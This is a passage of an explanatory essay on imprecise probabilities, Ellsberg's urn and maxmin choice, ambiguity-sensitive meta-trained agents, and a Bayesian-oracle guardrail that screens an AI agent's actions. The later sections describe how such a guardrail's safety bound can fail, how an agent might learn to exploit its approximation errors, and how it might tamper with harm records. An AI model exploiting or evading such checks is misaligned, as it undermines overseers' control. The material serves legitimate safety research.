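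Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, answers that an ordinary hierarchical Bayesian model already represents the difference in the spread of the forecaster's probabilities for each coin's bias. Lassiter proposes treating that spread as the imprecision. Jaynes's density over probabilities records the same information.

Lassiter also argues that hierarchical models learn much more plausibly than credal sets do from a starting point of total ignorance. A coin with an unknown bias shows why. A common family of priors has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, and after $n_H$ heads in $t$ tosses it forecasts heads with probability

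$$\frac{n_H + a}{t + a + b}.$$

The flat prior, with both parameters set to 1, gives a forecast of 0.5 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. A prior with $a = 1$ and $b = 9{,}999$ initially puts almost all its weight on heads being extremely rare, and after the same tosses it still gives a forecast of 0.005. The mirror-image prior gives 0.995. The forecasts of a committee containing every prior in the family therefore still cover every value between 0 and 1.

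The prior that made heads very unlikely gave a count of 50 a probability of about $10^{-107}$, compared with 1 in 101 for the flat prior. If a forecaster put any ordinary weights on the two priors, Bayes' rule would reduce the first one's weight to almost zero. The standard rule for credal sets updates each member separately, regardless of how well it predicted the data, so the first prior stays in the set. This objection applies to the standard rule, and a different rule could remove members that predicted very badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals of this kind and notes that they need more work.

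Defenders of credal sets have a stronger reply. If the evidence does not justify a precise probability for heads, it may not justify precise weights on the possible biases either. Putting weights on the sets of weights doesn't solve the problem, because those new weights need justifying too. Spreading the weights evenly doesn't always give a unique answer, because the result can depend on how someone describes the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate science, in which the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. Suppose we know only that the time is between one and four hours. If every time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50 percent chance that it exceeds two and a half hours. If every fall rate is equally likely instead, the chance is 20 percent.

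Lassiter accepts that a prior may include arbitrary choices but thinks they can be justified, because a forecaster can't learn without some initial bias. This is persuasive against a committee that includes every prior, but less so against the committee in the middle row of the table, which learns quickly without choosing a single weight. The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 are arbitrary too, but a forecaster might reasonably prefer a few rough limits to an exact number that no evidence supports. Someone who can name a best guess when forced to may still not have a precise belief, because people can pick a number under pressure without believing it.

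Hierarchical models therefore represent how much evidence lies behind a forecast. But they do not remove the arbitrariness that led some philosophers to reject precise probabilities, because the models include exact weights.

### What log-loss training shows about the dispute

Log loss requires a single probability for each outcome, so networks trained on it would produce precise forecasts whether or not precision was justified. Their close match to Bayesian averages is therefore no evidence that rational beliefs have to be precise.

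Training does remove the arbitrariness when prior weights rest on known frequencies. If a program picks the 0.8 coin for half of the training sequences, a prior weight of 0.5 on that coin matches its frequency in the data. Philosophers who favour credal sets accept precise weights in such cases. They are concerned with questions such as how warm the planet will be in 2080, for which no one has a long record of similar cases.

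In other cases, the precision that training produces is arbitrary. After a past that was very rare in training, a network still outputs an exact probability, but a second network with a different random starting point may output another, and the data hardly favour either. An unweighted group of such networks behaves much like a credal set. Their forecasts agree closely where data were plentiful and vary widely elsewhere.

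Log loss also offers some support to the practical defence of arbitrary weights. The regret bound for a mixture is a fixed number of bits, so poor weights on a short list of hypotheses add at most a small, fixed amount to the total loss of a forecaster who will see many outcomes. This bound is of little help to someone who must make an important decision before any outcomes arrive.

### One choice or several

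Suppose an agent chooses an action $a$, which leads to an outcome $o$ with utility $u(o)$. The agent's expected utility under each hypothesis, averaged with the posterior weights, is

$$\sum_h w_h \sum_o p_h(o \mid a)\,u(o) = \sum_o \Big[\sum_h w_h\,p_h(o \mid a)\Big] u(o).$$

The hypotheses appear only in the bracket on the right, which is the averaged forecast. Expected utility is linear in the weights, so any two posteriors with the same averaged forecast give every action the same value. A bet that pays a dollar on heads is worth 50 cents whether the coin is fair, comes from the drawer or has a bias that could be anything.

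The spread of the posterior matters once the agent can learn between choices. Suppose an agent is twice offered a bet on the same coin that wins $1 on heads and loses $1.10 on tails, and it sees a toss only if it bets. With a fair coin, each bet loses 5 cents on average, so the best plan is to decline both. With a coin from the drawer, the first bet also loses 5 cents on average, but half the time the coin lands heads. The forecast then rises to 0.68, and the second bet is worth about 33 cents. After a tail, the agent declines the second bet. The whole plan is worth about 11 cents, so an expected-utility maximizer accepts a first bet on the drawer coin that it would refuse on the fair one.

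Here the disagreement between the hypotheses makes the agent bolder. If it could watch the first toss without betting, the same disagreement would make it wait, because watching first and betting only after a head is worth about 16 cents. The agent would make this choice by comparing the value of the information with its price, though an observer might call it caution.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, even in a single choice. Economists call an uncertain outcome *risk* when its probabilities are known and *ambiguity* when they are partly or wholly unknown. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that separate the two. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "blue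 or yellow". All the bets pay the same prize.

People commonly prefer red to blue, and also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they take the bet whose probability is known. If they maximize expected payoff, no single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the colours, the first preference requires $r > b$. The second requires $b + y > r + y$, or $b > r$.

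A hierarchical model does not help, because the weights on the possible proportions still average out to one value each for $r$, $b$ and $y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a precise model can also represent the fact that some probabilities would change less than others after new evidence, but that this stability alone cannot justify preferring the known bet. Justifying that preference requires a change to the rule for choosing.

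The best-known alternative is the *maxmin* rule. It finds each option's lowest expected payoff under any member of the credal set, then selects the option where that payoff is highest.

| Bet | Chance of winning if all proportions have equal weight | Lowest chance in the credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

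Someone who chooses by the values in the middle column is indifferent in both choices, while someone who uses the last column shows Ellsberg's pattern. The minimax forecasts discussed earlier are chosen in a similar way, but with regret or log loss in place of payoff.

It is less clear that the pattern is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people are used to strangers offering bets because they have an advantage. A forecaster with precise beliefs would make exactly these choices if they suspected that the person offering the bet had put in few blue marbles when the bet was on blue, and few yellow marbles when it was on "red or yellow". The proportions would then depend on the bet, so the two inequalities would no longer contradict each other. Many experiments have found the pattern, but some suggest that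 it is rarer than economists usually assume.

The maxmin rule can also lead someone to pass up a sure gain. Adam Elga describes two bets on a coin about which nothing is known, offered one after the other. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. A maxmin chooser who considers each bet separately refuses both, because each could lose $10, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of $5. Someone who knew about both offers and evaluated them together would accept. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against credal sets, particular decision rules, or neither.

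Free information can also be unwelcome to a maxmin chooser. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The forecaster knows nothing about the claim, and paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. If the coin then lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads is now that of the claim, which for this forecaster could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the denial faces up. This widening is called *dilation*. Before looking at the coin, a maxmin chooser would accept a bet that wins $1.50 on heads and loses $1 on tails. After looking, they would refuse it whatever the coin showed, so they might even pay not to look. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information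 never has negative expected value for an expected-utility maximizer with precise probabilities.

### Agents trained to respond to disagreement

Meta-trained agents come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in simple tasks, as experiments with slot machines have shown. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that this makes them *ambiguity-neutral*, since in a new situation they act as if they knew the probabilities. Ordinary meta-training maximizes only the average payoff over randomly drawn tasks, so it gives an agent no reason to treat an ambiguous bet differently from a risky one with the same average payoff.

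To produce agents that do respond to ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the experience that the agents learn from. Their main task offers a choice between two urns of ten marbles. A green marble pays 1, a red one costs 1 and a white one pays nothing. One urn holds marbles of a single colour and the other holds a mixture. The training has two stages:

1. Twenty networks with different random starting points learn the task separately, on urns that contain only red, green and white marbles. These networks form the ensemble.
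2. A further network, the meta-policy, learns to choose between the urns while the ensemble stays fixed. Its urns may also contain blue marbles, which the ensemble has never seen. For each urn, it receives only the mean and the spread of the twenty networks' value estimates.

The researchers restricted the meta-policy's input so that it had to learn what usually happens when the ensemble disagrees, rather than just learn to recognize blue marbles. They then tested the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the meta-policy. The alternative was always an urn full of white marbles, with a certain payoff of zero.

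The ensemble's estimates spread out as the share of yellow marbles rose. As this happened, agents trained with a reward of −1 for blue marbles chose the white urn more often, while agents trained with a reward of 1 or 2 for them chose the mixed urn more often. The results were similar when agents could not see the contents of the urns and had to learn about them from 20 successive draws.

In a larger test, an agent walked around a room with 20 marbles and could see only two squares in each direction. Grey marbles were new to it. Over 200 layouts, agents with good experience of unfamiliar marbles collected more grey ones than agents with bad experience. The agents with bad experience also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding both red and grey ones made the green ones harder to reach. The meta-policy here received the ensemble's raw estimates, and it detected unfamiliar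 marbles from unusual averages as well as from disagreement.

These experiments show that agents can learn caution about the unfamiliar and carry it over to new objects, but they are weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense. An agent with a precise belief that unfamiliar marbles usually cost 1 would also avoid the yellow ones, and bad experience with blue marbles is a good reason to hold that belief. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that a pessimistic prior cannot account for Ellsberg's pattern, because someone who avoids the ambiguous urn out of pessimism should switch to it when the payoffs of the colours are swapped. None of their five experiments includes such a swap, so the results do not rule out pessimism as the explanation.

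The ensemble also measures disagreement between networks, not between hypotheses. Twenty networks trained well on the drawer would all give the same averaged forecast, so the meta-policy would have no disagreement to respond to, however far apart the two coins' own forecasts were. This kind of agent is therefore cautious in situations its training didn't cover, but neutral about any uncertainty it learned to average over.

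### Searching for a cautious hypothesis

A different approach keeps the hypotheses within a single posterior and uses them separately when an action might do harm. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.95 and gives an action a 0.001 probability of causing harm. A rival with a weight of 0.05 gives it a probability of 0.3. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.3 \approx 0.016.$$

A safety rule that forbids actions whose average probability of harm exceeds 0.05 permits this one, whose average is 0.016. A rule that applies the same limit to the worst plausible hypothesis forbids it, because the probability of harm under that hypothesis is 0.3. If a system outputs only the average, we can't apply the second rule.

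*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and rejects those that are too dangerous. The paper starts with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. Taking a vote fails if the expert who is right is in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any expert gives is at least as high as the correct one. When some theories fit the data better than others, the difficulty is deciding which ones to consider.

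One proven bound applies when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then selects the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.00095 and 0.015, so it selects the rival and uses 0.3 as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so any other theory with a larger product must predict a higher probability of harm. The theorem guarantees that the bound eventually holds, but not how soon.

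The other bound holds at every moment and does not require independent observations. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, and then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that this figure is never below the true probability of harm, with a chance of at least $1 - \delta$, provided that

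$$\alpha < \delta \times \text{the true theory's prior weight}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the average of the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight never increases. Suppose the coin from the drawer is the 0.8 coin. Its weight starts at 0.5, so the reciprocal is 2. After one toss, the reciprocal is 1.25 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 2. A quantity like this rarely grows very large, so the chance that the true theory's weight ever drops below $\delta$ times its prior weight is at most $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the 0.8 coin's weight would have to fall below 0.025, which requires tails to get three ahead of heads. The chance that this ever happens is 1 in 64, which is below the 5 percent bound.

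In the harm example, suppose both hypotheses had a prior weight of one half. A 95 percent guarantee then requires an $\alpha$ below 0.025. The rival's current weight of 0.05 is above that, so the guardrail keeps the rival and blocks the action. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the guardrail would drop the rival and estimate the harm at 0.001, well below the average of 0.016. A badly chosen $\alpha$ can therefore make the method less cautious than averaging.

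Keeping several hypotheses can also protect the system that records harm from tampering. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weight. A guardrail that keeps both can reject the first action that would corrupt the records, if such tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm.

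### When the bound fails

All of this depends on the true theory being on the list with a positive prior weight. If it is missing, the guardrail can be confidently wrong. Suppose tails is the harmful outcome and the forecaster mistakes a 0.6 coin for one from the drawer. Once the posterior settles on the 0.8 coin, the guardrail drops the 0.2 coin for any ordinary $\alpha$ and puts the probability of harm at 0.2, when it is actually 0.4. An unsigned online essay, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that nobody can check this condition independently, because confirming that the list contains an adequate theory of the world is much the same problem as confirming that the system is safe.

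Even when the true theory is on the list, a designer must choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory it is. On a finite list, the designer can safely base $\alpha$ on the smallest prior weight. An infinite list has no smallest weight, so for any fixed $\alpha$, the guarantee doesn't cover some theories that could be true. If the true theory is complex and has a prior weight of one in a million, a 95 percent guarantee would require the guardrail to consider theories with less than a ten-millionth of the posterior weight. Among so many theories, there may well be one that predicts disaster from almost any action.

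Bengio and colleagues list further problems they have not solved. The calculation needs posterior weights for full theories of the world, and such theories are far too large to handle exactly. They suggest training neural networks to approximate these weights and to search for cautious theories, but the approximations will contain errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit those errors. Someone also has to define harm in a way that lets every theory assign it a probability.

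### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features raise its reward. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each guardrail, including one that limits the average probability of harm and one that uses the true probability, which the agent doesn't know.

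With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected very little and the game often exploded. In between, its results were similar to those of the guardrail based on the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The experiment does not show that searching for a cautious hypothesis balances safety and reward better than averaging. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, so only very strict settings are provably safe.

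In the harm example, suppose the action brings a benefit of 1 and the harm would be a loss of 20. The action is then worth about 0.68 on average, so a guardrail that forbids it gives up that much per case on average. If the weights are right, the action is almost harmless in 95 percent of such cases. Even without a guardrail, maximizing expected utility would rule out the action if the harm were more than about 63 times as large as the benefit.

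A designer who wants more caution could also keep the average and lower the limit from 0.05 to 0.01. This would forbid the action in the example, but it would also forbid an action that every hypothesis gives a 0.016 probability of harm, which a limit of 0.05 on the worst plausible hypothesis would permit. A limit on the average treats actions with the same average probability of harm alike, while a limit on the worst plausible hypothesis is stricter when the hypotheses disagree. The theorem does not establish whether disagreement justifies this extra strictness, which is the question raised by Ellsberg's urn.

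If the disagreement can be resolved safely, the guardrail won't block a harmless action for long. After three harmless trials, the rival hypothesis in the example would have a weight of about 0.018, and a guardrail with an $\alpha$ just under 0.025 would drop it and permit the action. The guardrail that multiplies weight by harm would need eight harmless trials, which may be easy to run in a simulation or a small pilot. If the only way to learn is to take the action itself, the guardrail prevents the trials that would show the action to be safe, and the ban can last indefinitely.
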